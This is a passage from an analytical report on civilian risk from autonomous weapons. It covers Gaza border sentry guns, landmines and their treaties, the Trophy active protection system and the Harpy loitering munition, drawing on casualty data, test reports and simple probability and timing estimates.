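Far more people live and work beside the Gaza fence. *Between the Fence and a Hard Place* (2010), a study by the United Nations humanitarian office (OCHA) and the World Food Programme, estimated that Israeli land restrictions covered 17% of Gaza's land and 35% of its farmland, and directly affected about 113,000 people. The restricted areas contained seven schools, and people farmed there or collected rubble and scrap metal to sell. Protesters also went there, and four were injured during demonstrations on 30 March 2010.

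Palestinian armed groups used the same fields to plant explosives and fire at Israeli patrols. OCHA and WFP counted four Israeli soldiers killed in or near the restricted areas in the 18 months after January 2009. The presence of fighters made it harder to tell who was dangerous, and more important to do so correctly.

Armies would call both places keep-out zones. Civilians can hardly reach the one in Korea, but in Gaza they were ordered to stay out and could not be sure what the order was. Leaflets dropped in May 2009 warned them to stay at least 300 metres from the fence, but OCHA and WFP found that soldiers enforced restrictions up to 1,000 or 1,500 metres away. No markers on the ground showed the boundary, so people estimated the risk from experience and thought it was higher, for example, in fog or for anyone with a donkey cart.

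Even a clearly marked boundary would not determine whether a gun may fire, because a farmer who disobeys an order to stay away is still a civilian. Such an order makes an autonomous weapon safer to use in an area only to the extent that people know about the order and can obey it. Many of these families depended on the land, which made obeying hard.

### Harm that can be tied to the guns

From the end of Israel's offensive in January 2009 to July 2010, OCHA and WFP recorded that Israeli forces killed 22 civilians, including six children, and injured 146 in the restricted areas, which included fishing waters. According to the study, soldiers often enforced the restrictions with the remote-controlled guns, but they also fired from tanks and drones. The totals do not separate casualties by weapon, so they do not show how many civilians Sentry Tech killed.

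One of the injured was Mohammed Abu Wardeh, a 22-year-old rubble collector who was working about 400 metres from the fence in May 2010 when a bullet went through his leg. Two or three hundred people were working there, and many displayed white cloths to show they were civilians. He was within the guns' 1.5 km range, but the study does not identify the weapon that hit him.

The clearest case is an attempted attack in December 2009. Greenberg reports in *IDF Unveils Gaza Border Defense System* that the army released footage of the system targeting a Palestinian during the attempt. Soldiers found a ladder, ropes and explosives. Haaretz wrote in 2010 that operators had apparently shot "several dozens" of people, whom it described as terrorists, in the system's first two years. The army refused to give a number. Without names or independent investigations, no one can check how many were civilians.

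People, not machines, decided to fire in these cases. If operators shot civilians, someone had judged each civilian to be a threat or had ordered the shot for another reason, and requiring human approval did not prevent the shootings.

### The guns and the line in 2026

South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017. StrategyPage reported in 2020 that the South Korean army had tested the Super aEgis II extensively in automatic mode, but testing does not show that the army deployed it in that mode. The current status of sentry guns on the Korean border is unclear.

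Remote-controlled guns were still on the Gaza fence in 2016, when Harris (2016) saw a camera and a machine gun that soldiers controlled from an observation room. In *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans*, Mohanna and Bigot (2026) report that residents avoid rooftops and limit their movements in open areas because of guns mounted on cranes. "Automatic" can mean only that a gun keeps firing while someone holds the trigger, so the word does not establish that these guns choose their own targets.

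The restricted area has also grown. By July, it covered about 65% of Gaza's land, and most of it was off limits to residents (UN News, 2026). Its edge, which residents call the yellow line, keeps moving. *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home* (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026) describes concrete blocks marking the line in Gaza City, where one man was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time. According to a UN statement in DevelopmentAid's *Expanding areas under Israeli control in Gaza increase risks to civilians*, many of those killed were reportedly moving through areas without clear markings. The statement does not attribute these deaths to sentry guns.

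A moving line also removes one of the main advantages of a fixed gun. Operators in 2010 could learn who normally came to a particular field, but that knowledge helps little once those people have fled and strangers are sheltering nearby.

Commanders can change the danger by changing the firing rules, without modifying the guns. In June 2026, field officers said that troops near the yellow line now had orders to arrest people rather than use lethal fire (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). The military denied that the rules had changed.

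## Mines: fixed weapons without supervision

Commanders can change a sentry gun's orders overnight, but they cannot change how most mines respond to whoever comes along. That response stays the same until the mine explodes, breaks down or is cleared. Most fixed autonomous weapons have an operator who can step in, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from staying still. Mines help separate the two effects because they stay still but have no operator.

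### Why the ICRC counts mines and the Pentagon does not

The ICRC considers a mine autonomous because whoever or whatever it detects sets it off. By this definition, a command-detonated mine is not autonomous, even if it has the same casing and explosive, because a soldier sets it off.

The US Department of Defense directive gives no reason for excluding mines, which would otherwise seem to fit its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The department's separate landmine policy may fully explain the exclusion. But many mines would also fail the directive's requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. A pressure mine, for example, cannot stop itself or contact an operator.

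### Weight, magnetism and sound

In the simplest landmine, enough weight on a pressure plate sets off the main charge. That weight is the mine's target profile, so a farmer can trigger it as easily as a soldier can.

The BLU-91/B, an American anti-vehicle mine that aircraft scatter from a dispenser called Gator, detonates without contact. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an online collection of weapon photographs, describes a fuze that reacts to magnetic influence and a shaped charge, which concentrates the blast in one direction. The investigative group Bellingcat reports in *Evidence Points to US Scattering Mines over Iranian Village* that the mine arms itself two minutes after release. Most pedestrians will not trigger its magnetic sensor, but the sensor cannot distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry.

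The CAPTOR encapsulated torpedo had the most selective target profile of the three. Moored in deep water, it listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a submarine, the capsule released a Mark 46 torpedo, which searched for the target with its own sonar. Nobody could recall the weapon, but the risk to civilians was low because very few travel by submarine. The main danger was probably to friendly submarines, since the sound of a submarine may not reveal whose it is. A narrow target profile can thus make up for some of the missing supervision, but only while the area stays empty.

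### How the danger adds up

Mines do well on several of the ICRC's eight factors for predictability because they have one task, never move and do not change how they function. But they do badly on duration and supervision.

The longer a mine stays active, the more likely it is to harm a civilian. Suppose the chance that a civilian sets off a mine on any given day is 1 in 10,000. If *p* is that daily chance and the mine stays active for *T* days, the chance that it harms a civilian in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

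| Time the mine stays active | Chance that a civilian sets it off |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0.02% |
| 15 days | 0.15% |
| 1 year | 3.6% |
| 10 years | 31% |
| 30 years | 67% |

The mine's accuracy and surroundings are the same in every row of the table. In practice the surroundings change, usually for the worse, because civilians flee while armies fight over a minefield and come back when the fighting stops.

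This happened in Syria, where many people returned home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover ordnance rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that a co-author of *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, attributed the increase to these returns. An army could have correctly judged in 2015 that a field had no civilians in it, and a mine it laid there could still have killed a farmer ten years later.

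Mines do not always stay in place. Amnesty International USA warns that even mild flooding or rain can shift them from their mapped positions. People also move them, and children in particular may pick up explosive items that they mistake for toys.

Clearing a country's mines often takes decades. Of the 32 Mine Ban Treaty members that Landmine Monitor (2025) listed with current clearance deadlines, 26 had been working on clearance for at least 20 years. Croatia needed almost 30 years to become mine-free. Much of the harm comes from uncertainty about where the mines are. In 2024 treaty members released about 1,115 km² of suspected land for use. They released 80% of it through non-technical survey, which relies on records and interviews rather than physical clearance, so people had presumably been avoiding large areas that contained no mines.

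### What the casualty figures count

Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. Civilians were 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children were half of the civilian casualties whose age was known. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891.

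The Monitor's figures include casualties from mines of all types, cluster munition remnants and other explosive remnants of war, so not all of these people should be counted as victims of autonomous weapons. A shell that failed to explode on impact may kill someone who picks it up, but it has no target profile and was never meant to be set off by a victim.

The Monitor's figures for 2024 give a better idea of the share due to mines. Improvised mines, which armed groups build and victims set off, caused 2,077 casualties that year, and manufactured antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. Together they accounted for 58% of the 6,279 casualties. The remainder includes casualties from anti-vehicle mines and leftover ordnance. Improvised mines, however crude, are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

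The totals are also incomplete. Landmine Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) identified 296 casualties in Nigeria in 2025, while the Nigerian government reported 577 from antipersonnel mines alone. Armies at war often conceal their losses, so the recorded civilian share may be somewhat too high. Even so, mines injure and kill far more civilians than any other weapon that selects its own targets.

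### Fences and warning signs

The oldest way to protect civilians from mines is to keep them away. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires fencing, monitoring and other protective measures. It also applies the ban on area bombardment to mines, so an army may not treat several separate military targets in a town as one large target and mine the whole area.

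A fence constrains the environment of a weapon that cannot recognise civilians. Fencing works best when soldiers lay mines by hand on ground they continue to hold, because they can record each mine's position and repair the fence. It is much less practical for mines that aircraft scatter over enemy territory. An average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, according to a US Army report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fencing it would take 1.7 km of wire, and the force that dropped the mines has nobody there to put up the fence.

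People may also enter a marked minefield because they need what is inside. The Monitor found that men and boys were most at risk, mainly because of their work and because they knowingly took risks out of poverty. Those in danger included herders, forest workers and scrap metal collectors, much like the people who kept working beside the Gaza fence.

### Mines that stop working

Engineers can instead limit how long a mine stays dangerous. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time. A self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential part, such as its battery, runs out. Many mines have both features, with deactivation as the backup.

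The 1907 Hague convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The convention also requires every possible precaution for peaceful ships and forbids laying these mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping, though a navy can nearly always name a second purpose. Because it covers only contact mines, it does not apply to mines like CAPTOR, which reacts to sound.

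Amended Protocol II sets failure limits for antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, and the backup feature that deactivates the mine fails independently, the backup can fail in about 1% of cases, since 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

In 2020 Pentagon officials said that the chance of one of its antipersonnel mines still being active after the set period was 6 in 1 million, The Washington Times (2020) reported. That is far lower than the protocol requires. If an army scattered 10,000 mines, the protocol would allow up to 1,000 that had not destroyed themselves after 30 days and up to 10 working mines after 120 days. At the Pentagon's rate, most fields of that size would have no active mines left after the set period.

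That figure is the Pentagon's own, and a rate from tests may not hold for mines that land on rock or in mud. The figure also covers only mines that are still active. A mine that has deactivated itself still contains explosive, and a deminer who finds it can't safely assume that its battery is dead.

Amnesty International USA makes the more basic objection that self-destructing mines are just as indiscriminate as others, because the victim still triggers them and they cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. This is true while the mine is active, and the Pentagon's number concerns only what happens afterwards. In the hypothetical example above, a mine that reliably stops after 15 days is over 400 times less likely to harm a civilian than one that lasts 30 years. But that ratio holds only if the daily risk is the same, and the short-lived mine loses much of its advantage if an aircraft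 drops it beside an inhabited village.

That may have happened in Iran in March 2026, when Iranian state media showed what appeared to be BLU-91/B mines near Shiraz. Three weapons experts whom Bellingcat consulted identified them as parts of the Gator system. Among the parties to the war, only the United States is known to have that system. US Central Command declined to comment, and CBS News could not verify the images. Several Iranian missile sites were nearby, which would be a plausible military reason to block the roads.

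The mines could be set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Villagers could not know which setting applied, and Bellingcat noted that the mines might also go off before the set time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they can detonate when civilians move them. Self-destruction limits how long this can happen, but it also adds an explosion that people nearby cannot predict.

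### Putting a soldier in charge of the explosion

Command detonation turns a mine from an autonomous weapon into a remote-controlled one. A soldier watches the ground and fires the mine by wire or radio, so a surrendering soldier or a passing farmer does not set it off. The soldier watching may still misidentify someone, as the operator of a remote-controlled sentry gun may.

This remedy requires the manpower that mines are supposed to save. Someone has to stay within sight of the ground, or keep a camera and a link working, for as long as the mine is needed. The enemy can kill the observer or jam the radio. An army short of soldiers may therefore prefer mines that work unattended, although the lack of supervision also makes them dangerous later.

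### The ban

By 1997 most states had decided that restricting antipersonnel mines was not enough. The Mine Ban Treaty of that year prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring mines designed for a person to set off. As Just Security points out, it also bans self-destructing antipersonnel mines because they endanger civilians. It permits command-detonated mines and anti-vehicle mines, so it would allow the BLU-91/B.

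Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the ICRC credits the treaty with a vast decrease in victims. Myanmar and Russia, which never joined, have recently used mines extensively. Armed groups in many countries also lay improvised mines, whether or not the government has joined the treaty.

The United States is not a member either, but has limited its own use of mines to varying degrees. A 2020 Department of Defense policy required every landmine, including those laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days. The Biden administration then prohibited antipersonnel mines everywhere except on the Korean Peninsula. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that policy in a memo of 2 December 2025, calling mines a "force multiplier" in a dangerous period, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.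 Interim guidance in the Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* keeps the protocol's requirements that scattered antipersonnel mines self-destruct, self-deactivate and be detectable.

### Five governments leave

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and early 2026, the first states to do so. All five border Russia or lie near it, and The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the departing governments cited the threat of Russian aggression. Lebanon joined in 2026, bringing the treaty's membership to 162.

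Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty while at war. The treaty does not allow this, and it also prevents a state from completing a withdrawal during an armed conflict. The Monitor called the suspension unlawful and has found that Ukraine uses antipersonnel mines, though the scale of Ukraine's use is much less certain than the scale of Russia's.

The military case for mines is that they slow an attack and save soldiers. The US Army report on Gator lists four uses for them, which are to "disrupt, fix, turn, or block" enemy movement. A small army can mine part of a long border and concentrate its troops on the rest, which is important for a country like Estonia. Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian mine-clearance organisation. That is more than a quarter of the number treaty members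 have destroyed. Finland plans to produce one million from 2028.

Raymond Johansen, the secretary general of Norwegian People's Aid, replied that antipersonnel mines have very limited value in modern warfare, harm almost only civilians and go on killing long after a war ends. American experience gives some support to the claim about limited military value. The United States fought several wars between 1991 and the mid-2010s but reported using antipersonnel mines only once, when it used a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. However, the American military seldom had to hold a long front against a large invading army, and both sides in Ukraine evidently consider the mines useful. The claim that mines harm almost only civilians is overstated if casualty records omit soldiers. The claim that they go on killing long after a war is well supported, and Teknisk Ukeblad reports that treaty members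 cleared 18% less mined land in 2025 than in 2024.

Buying mines does not commit the five countries to laying them, and they could still choose models that deactivate themselves, record where they lay them and fence off the minefields. They would probably lay most of them on their own territory to stop an invasion, so the civilians who later returned to that land would be their own citizens.

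## Trophy: automatic defence on a moving vehicle

Trophy, an active protection system made by the Israeli company Rafael, shoots down rockets and missiles just before they hit the armoured vehicle it is mounted on, without waiting for anyone's approval. Unlike a mine, which stays in one place and has no operator, it moves with the vehicle, and the crew can switch it off at any time. Israel has used it on Merkava tanks since 2011, and the United States, Germany and Norway have since fitted it to their own tanks.

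Active protection systems are older than Trophy. Boulanin counted 17 models, the oldest from 1978. The first to enter service, the Soviet Drozd, covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side.

### From radar to interception

Trophy's radar covers every side of the vehicle at once. Janes, a defence publisher, describes four radar antennas around the turret and two rotating launchers. According to Leonardo DRS (2023), Rafael's American partner, the radar detects and classifies an incoming object, and the computer tracks it, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. The launcher fires only if the object endangers the vehicle. Like a close-in gun, an active protection system classifies objects by speed and trajectory, which lets it ignore birds and most bullets.

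To predict a hit, the computer extends the object's path and calculates how close it will come to the vehicle. Rafael has not published its method, but basic geometry gives an estimate. If *r* is the object's distance and *θ* is the angle between its course and a straight line to the vehicle's centre, it will pass about *r* sin *θ* from the centre. A rocket 100 metres away that is 1 degree off course passes 1.7 metres from the centre and probably hits a tank it approaches from the front. At 2 degrees, it passes 3.5 metres from the centre and misses.

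The vehicle's movement complicates this. A tank driving across the rocket's path at 15 metres per second moves 5 metres while the rocket covers the last 100, which could turn a hit into a miss. The computer must therefore use the rocket's motion relative to the tank.

If the computer predicts a hit, one launcher turns towards the threat and fires a set of explosively formed projectiles, which are pieces of metal that an explosive charge shapes and throws at high speed. A Rafael executive told Breaking Defense in 2018 that a small number of the projectiles strike a specific point on the warhead, ideally disabling it before it detonates. A mechanical arm then reloads the launcher.

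### A third of a second

A rocket flying at 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. The table assumes constant speed and, for illustration, an interception 10 metres from the vehicle.

| Rocket fired from | Time to reach the vehicle | Time to reach the interception point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.17 s | 0.13 s |
| 100 m | 0.33 s | 0.30 s |
| 400 m | 1.33 s | 1.30 s |
| 3,000 m | 10 s | 9.97 s |

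Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. If a rocket were fired from 100 metres away, that would leave about 0.05 seconds for everything else, including detecting the rocket, turning the launcher and firing. A person would have no time to judge whether the alarm was genuine.

The minimum distance also depends on how quickly the system reacts. The 400-metre minimum given earlier is for a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds, while one that reacts in half a millisecond needs only 10 metres. Boulanin took the 400-metre figure from Feickert's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016), a report for the US Congress. A missile at 300 metres per second travels 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the 400-metre figure presumably allows for a faster missile or other delays.

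The crew may not understand what happened until afterwards. Israel Hayom's *Israeli tank protection system has transformed land warfare* (2021) describes a 2011 recording of a tank crew on the Gaza border. The crew was reporting a figure near a building when an alert sounded and a missile appeared. The soldiers then told one another that they were supposed to be dead.

Supervising Trophy therefore means deciding when to have it switched on. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that crews normally leave it on for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey. If it misfires, they can shut it down before it fires again, but they cannot prevent harm from the first shot. Even a Phalanx operator has only about four seconds to intervene. The US directive nevertheless exempts automatic defences of crewed vehicles from its senior-level review.

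A missile fired from three kilometres away might leave the crew time to veto the interception, but they would rarely have reason to do so when the missile is heading for their own tank.

When nobody is on board, the operator needs a radio link to turn Trophy off. Boulanin, citing the ICRC meeting, writes that Trophy reportedly shuts down if an unmanned vehicle loses contact with its operator. According to the ICRC's summary of that discussion, however, the speaker said that nobody should use the system with unreliable communications, and that an operator who let it keep running without contact would be accountable. A rule that people must follow is a weaker safeguard than an automatic shutdown.

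### Travelling is different from searching

Trophy's crew can take it into a crowded street, but the system only reacts to objects flying at its own vehicle and does not search for targets. Unless it malfunctions, it fires only after someone else has fired.

Another speaker at the ICRC meeting divided the autonomy of missiles into three abilities: moving and navigating, telling targets apart, and launching attacks or setting goals. Trophy does not move or navigate by itself, because a person drives the vehicle. It can tell targets apart, but only incoming projectiles. It can launch an attack by itself, but it cannot set itself a new goal.

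The searching munition in the earlier example scanned about a hundred civilian vehicles in one flight, and any of them might have resembled a target. A tank with Trophy could drive past the same vehicles and none would fit the target profile, which is an object flying at the tank like a rocket. The tank's movement therefore adds few objects that Trophy might attack by mistake.

As the vehicle moves, the number of people near Trophy when it fires changes. Suppose, for illustration, that fragments can hurt people within 20 metres, an area of about 1,260 square metres. In farmland with ten people per square kilometre, that area would contain 0.013 people on average. In a street with one person for every 50 square metres, it would contain 25. Roughly 2,000 times more people are exposed in the street, although the rocket and the computer's decision are the same. Injuries might not rise by the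 same ratio, because walls would shelter some people in the street and fragments do not spread evenly.

The commander therefore has to assess proportionality for the people along the whole route before the vehicle sets off with Trophy on. The ICRC speaker accepted that the commander would be responsible for any use that caused disproportionate civilian harm.

Trophy may also affect which routes commanders choose. Shephard Media's video *TROPHY® APS*, sponsored by Rafael, advertises deployment in areas where vehicles could not previously manoeuvre. If commanders send tanks into streets they would otherwise have avoided, residents face danger from the tank's main gun and tracks as well as from the interceptor.

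Return fire is another danger that a count of interceptions would not include. Trophy calculates where a rocket came from and passes the location to the crew and to nearby vehicles. If the rocket came from a building, an accurate location does not show who else is inside. On 20 March 2011, Trophy calculated that a missile fired from Gaza would miss and did not intercept it, but the crew used the launch location to attack the source. In such cases Trophy provides decision support, and people choose whether to shoot.

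### Who gets hurt beside the tank

Leonardo DRS describes the interception as "kinetic (non-explosive)". The projectiles contain no explosive when they reach the rocket, but an explosion forms them at the launcher. Some may miss or pass through the rocket and keep going. The rocket's warhead may also explode, as it does in some test videos, and scatter debris at a height where people are standing.

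Without Trophy, the rocket might explode against the armour, which would also endanger bystanders and could kill the crew. Interception moves part of the danger away from the hull and towards people who have no armour, but it does not necessarily increase the total danger. Trophy does not intercept a rocket that is going to miss the tank, even if the rocket is heading for a house behind it.

The Rafael executive claimed that the risk of harm to nearby troops or civilians was below 1%, even when the warhead explodes. The published remark does not define "nearby" or give the data behind the figure. If the figure applies to each interception, a risk just under 1% would mean about a 63% chance of at least one harmful incident in 100 interceptions (1 − 0.99^100), while a risk of 0.1% would mean about 10%. Both rates fit the claim, so it is little help in predicting harm over a long war.

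One safeguard is to restrict where the system can fire. Leonardo DRS advertises "protection zones" that users can define for different situations. When American soldiers tried Iron Fist, a rival Israeli system, on Bradley troop carriers in 2022, senior sergeants asked for a way to put individual zones on standby while troops got in and out. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, a summary by the Pentagon's test office, recommended that the Army consider this. While a zone is on standby, however, the vehicle loses protection on the side where soldiers are climbing out.

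Infantry can also keep their distance. According to Rafael, Israeli procedures already tell them to stay well away from armoured vehicles, mainly to avoid being run over. In combat they often shelter behind a tank anyway, and the executive said that Trophy had not changed this. He also said that some interceptions had happened while a commander's head was out of the hatch, and that none of these commanders was injured. These cases are encouraging, but the company that sells the system selected them. Civilians have no such training and may not know that a passing tank has Trophy.

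### What the American tests measured

The US Army tested Trophy on Abrams tanks in three phases, and DOT&E reported on each.

| Testing completed | Live-fire tests | Conditions | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46 | Mostly basic | Countered most threats |
| 2019 | 62 | Some with rain, clutter or concrete walls | Evaluation unfinished when DOT&E reported |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 39 | Some with gunfire, nearby vehicles or turning turrets | Intercepted most threats in basic conditions |

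These results are more independent than Rafael's, but the early ones somewhat overstate Trophy's performance. DOT&E disclosed that in the 2017 tests of basic performance, the programme manager changed or dropped any engagement that the manufacturer did not expect to succeed. The Army also relied heavily on contractors to set Trophy up.

Rafael advertises a success rate above 90%. DOT&E's "most" is too vague to confirm or contradict that figure, and its detailed assessments are classified. Breaking Defense reported that American testers had fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times without a kill. A tank can survive a failed interception, so this result doesn't show how often Trophy hits the rocket.

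Seven of the 2017 tests collected data on fragments to estimate the risk to soldiers on foot. DOT&E's public summaries from 2018, 2019 and 2022 do not include the results. They mainly cover protection for the people inside the vehicle. In 2022, for example, DOT&E found that the Abrams's armour coped adequately with debris from both the rocket and the interceptor.

Tests of another system give a rough idea of how forceful the debris can be. DOT&E found that Iron Curtain, which the Army tested on the lighter Stryker vehicle, regularly left the Stryker's armour damaged even after a successful interception. Iron Curtain's mechanism differs from Trophy's, so these results do not apply directly to Trophy.

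The Army also practised with Trophy in a mock battle in late 2018, but could not simulate casualties as they occurred. According to DOT&E, this made it harder for the unit to develop tactics for crews and platoons using the system. With simulated casualties, the exercise could have tested tactics such as rules about where infantry should stand.

### Gaza and Lebanon

In the 2014 Gaza war, Israel reported more than a dozen interceptions by Trophy and far fewer armoured vehicles lost than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in terrain and opponent, so Trophy may not account for the whole improvement. Israel deployed Trophy in Gaza again after October 2023 and in Lebanon in 2024. Its Namer troop carriers, some of which have Trophy, also fought in Lebanon in 2026.

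There is no reliable public count of the civilians or soldiers hurt by Trophy's interceptions. The ICRC speaker said in 2016 that nobody had reported any civilian casualties. Boulanin repeats this for the 2014 war but cites the same meeting, so the two statements amount to one piece of evidence. Better evidence would be hard to get without investigators on the spot, because a person with fragment wounds in a street where a tank has been fighting may have been hit by the interceptor, the rocket or a shell.

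Trophy has misfired at least once. *Gaza*, Zitun's report for the Israeli news site Ynet, describes a tank in the northern Gaza Strip whose Trophy fired toward a nearby military vehicle. The charge hit open ground and injured nobody, and the brigade stopped its activity while technicians examined the tanks. The first explanation was that the system had misidentified the vehicle as hostile, which is puzzling because no vehicle moves like a rocket. A reflection may have registered on the radar as a projectile, but this is a guess.

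During the war that began in 2023, Ynetnews reported that the army had by then recorded 592 injuries and 40 deaths in operational accidents in Gaza. Those totals alone do not show how many of the accidents, if any, involved Trophy.

Leonardo DRS claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" for Trophy but gives no number. Trophy has operated for over 2 million hours worldwide, according to the Shephard video. A rate of one false firing per 100,000 hours would sound very low, but it would mean about 20 false firings over 2 million hours. The number of people hurt would depend on where the vehicles were.

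### Slower targets

Drones are weakening one of the best arguments for Trophy's safety, that hardly anything harmless flies at a tank as fast as a rocket. In October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop grenades on Israeli tanks. Janes reports that Rafael has since upgraded Trophy to counter drones and missiles that attack from above. Rafael's European joint venture showed a version with drone defences at a Paris arms fair in June 2026. Defence Industry Europe's *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features* says this gives the system a wider role.

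A grenade dropped from 50 metres takes about 3.2 seconds to fall and lands at about 31 metres per second, if air resistance is ignored. That is a tenth of the rocket's speed in the table, and not much faster than a thrown stone. The angle of approach helps distinguish the grenade from a stone, but a target profile that includes slow objects will generally cover more birds, civilian drones and other harmless objects. Better sensors could offset this, though probably not completely.

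Slower targets also weaken the case for firing without approval. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes five seconds to cover 100 metres, so a crew member who was already watching might have time to approve a shot at a single drone, but not if several arrived together.

More armies will soon face these choices. *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base* (Tzally Greenberg, 2026) reported a $351 million deal to equip Lithuanian, Dutch, Czech and Croatian tanks with the system. In November 2026, German troops in Lithuania added simpler protection against drones by fitting a metal mesh cage to a tank that already carries Trophy, according to Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank* (2026).

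## Harpy: a munition that searches for radars

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, searches for targets, whereas Trophy fires only after someone has fired at its vehicle. Harpy flies over enemy territory for hours, detects air defence radars by their signals and dives on one without further approval. Operators cannot stop the original version after launch.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy after the 1982 Lebanon war, in which Israel successfully attacked air defences with radar-homing missiles and decoy drones. Missile batteries need radars to find aircraft, so destroying the radars makes flying safer. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of Harpy.

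### From launch to dive

Harpy weighs 114 kg, has a wingspan of 2.4 metres and launches from a canister on a truck. Before launch, soldiers program the area where it will search and the radio frequencies of the radars it should attack. It then flies to the area by itself and turns on a seeker that picks up radar signals. If a signal matches one in its library, Harpy homes in on the source and dives into it with an explosive warhead.

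Watts and Bode report that Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling if the radar's crew switches the radar off in time. The enemy can therefore stop a strike that the soldiers who launched Harpy cannot call off. Harpy still achieves part of its purpose in this case, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles.

Armies can launch several Harpys together to cover one area, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*. IAI showed an updated version, Harpy NG, in 2016. It detects a wider range of frequencies, and soldiers can program it to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen place if it does not find its main target. Boulanin reports that Harpy NG also has a mode that keeps an operator in the loop.

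The limits on where Harpy attacks can be no more accurate than its navigation. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a product page from IAI's American partner, advertises the weapon for areas where satellite navigation does not work, but does not give the size of the weapon's navigation error there.

### A missile with a known target, and a munition with a camera

The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals, but its crew fires it at a particular radar. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a homing missile has too little time in the air to search a wide area, so it is useless unless someone already knows of a target. Harpy differs mainly in that it can stay in the air long enough to find a radar nobody knew about, which doesn't require a more sophisticated seeker than HARM's.

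| Weapon | Speed | Distance flown | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (Scharre and Horowitz) | Over 1,200 km/h | 90 km | About 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy (Scharre and Horowitz) | Up to 185 km/h | 500 km | At least 2.7 hours |
| Harpy (Watts and Bode) | 185 km/h assumed | Up to 1,665 km | 9 hours |

The two Harpy rows probably describe different versions, since Boulanin gives the nine-hour figure for Harpy NG. Watts and Bode also give a range of 200 km, which is presumably how far Harpy can operate from its launcher, not the total distance it flies.

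IAI's Harop, a slightly larger relative of Harpy, has cameras and a two-way data link. An operator directs it from a holding area towards a target, selects the target on the video and can abort the dive. Used this way, Harop is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Boulanin writes that it also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacks on air defences.

### Up to nine hours after the decision

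A Harpy flying at 185 km/h would reach a search area 200 km away in about 65 minutes, leaving almost eight hours, or 1,465 km of flight, for the search. If its seeker detects radars up to 10 km away on each side, it could scan about 29,000 km², nearly the area of Belgium. With the older figure of 500 km for total flight distance and a search area 100 km away, it could scan 8,000 km².

The 10 km is an assumption, and Harpy might detect a powerful radar from much further away. The calculation also assumes that Harpy flies at top speed and never scans the same ground twice. In practice, soldiers may confine it to a much smaller area. Harpy could cross a square 20 km on each side in about six and a half minutes, or roughly 70 times in eight hours, ignoring turns. Its long endurance would then mainly let it wait for someone to switch on a radar.

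Because of this wait, the strike may come up to nine hours after the commander's decision. A Harpy launched at 5 a.m. might find its first radar at 10 a.m., when the school next door is full. By then, refugees may have stopped nearby, or the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire. A mobile radar moving at 40 km/h can travel 200 km in those five hours, so even a careful survey before launch may cover the wrong site.

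Some cruise missiles also fly for hours, as Scharre and Horowitz note. But a cruise missile usually flies to a location that a commander has chosen, so its users can study the people and buildings there beforehand. Harpy's users have to do the same for every place in the search area where a radar might be.

### What a radar signal reveals

Air defence radars are among the clearest military targets. They transmit signals that few other objects produce, and civilians have little reason to own them. A radar cannot surrender or be too wounded to fight, but its crew can, and Harpy would not detect either.

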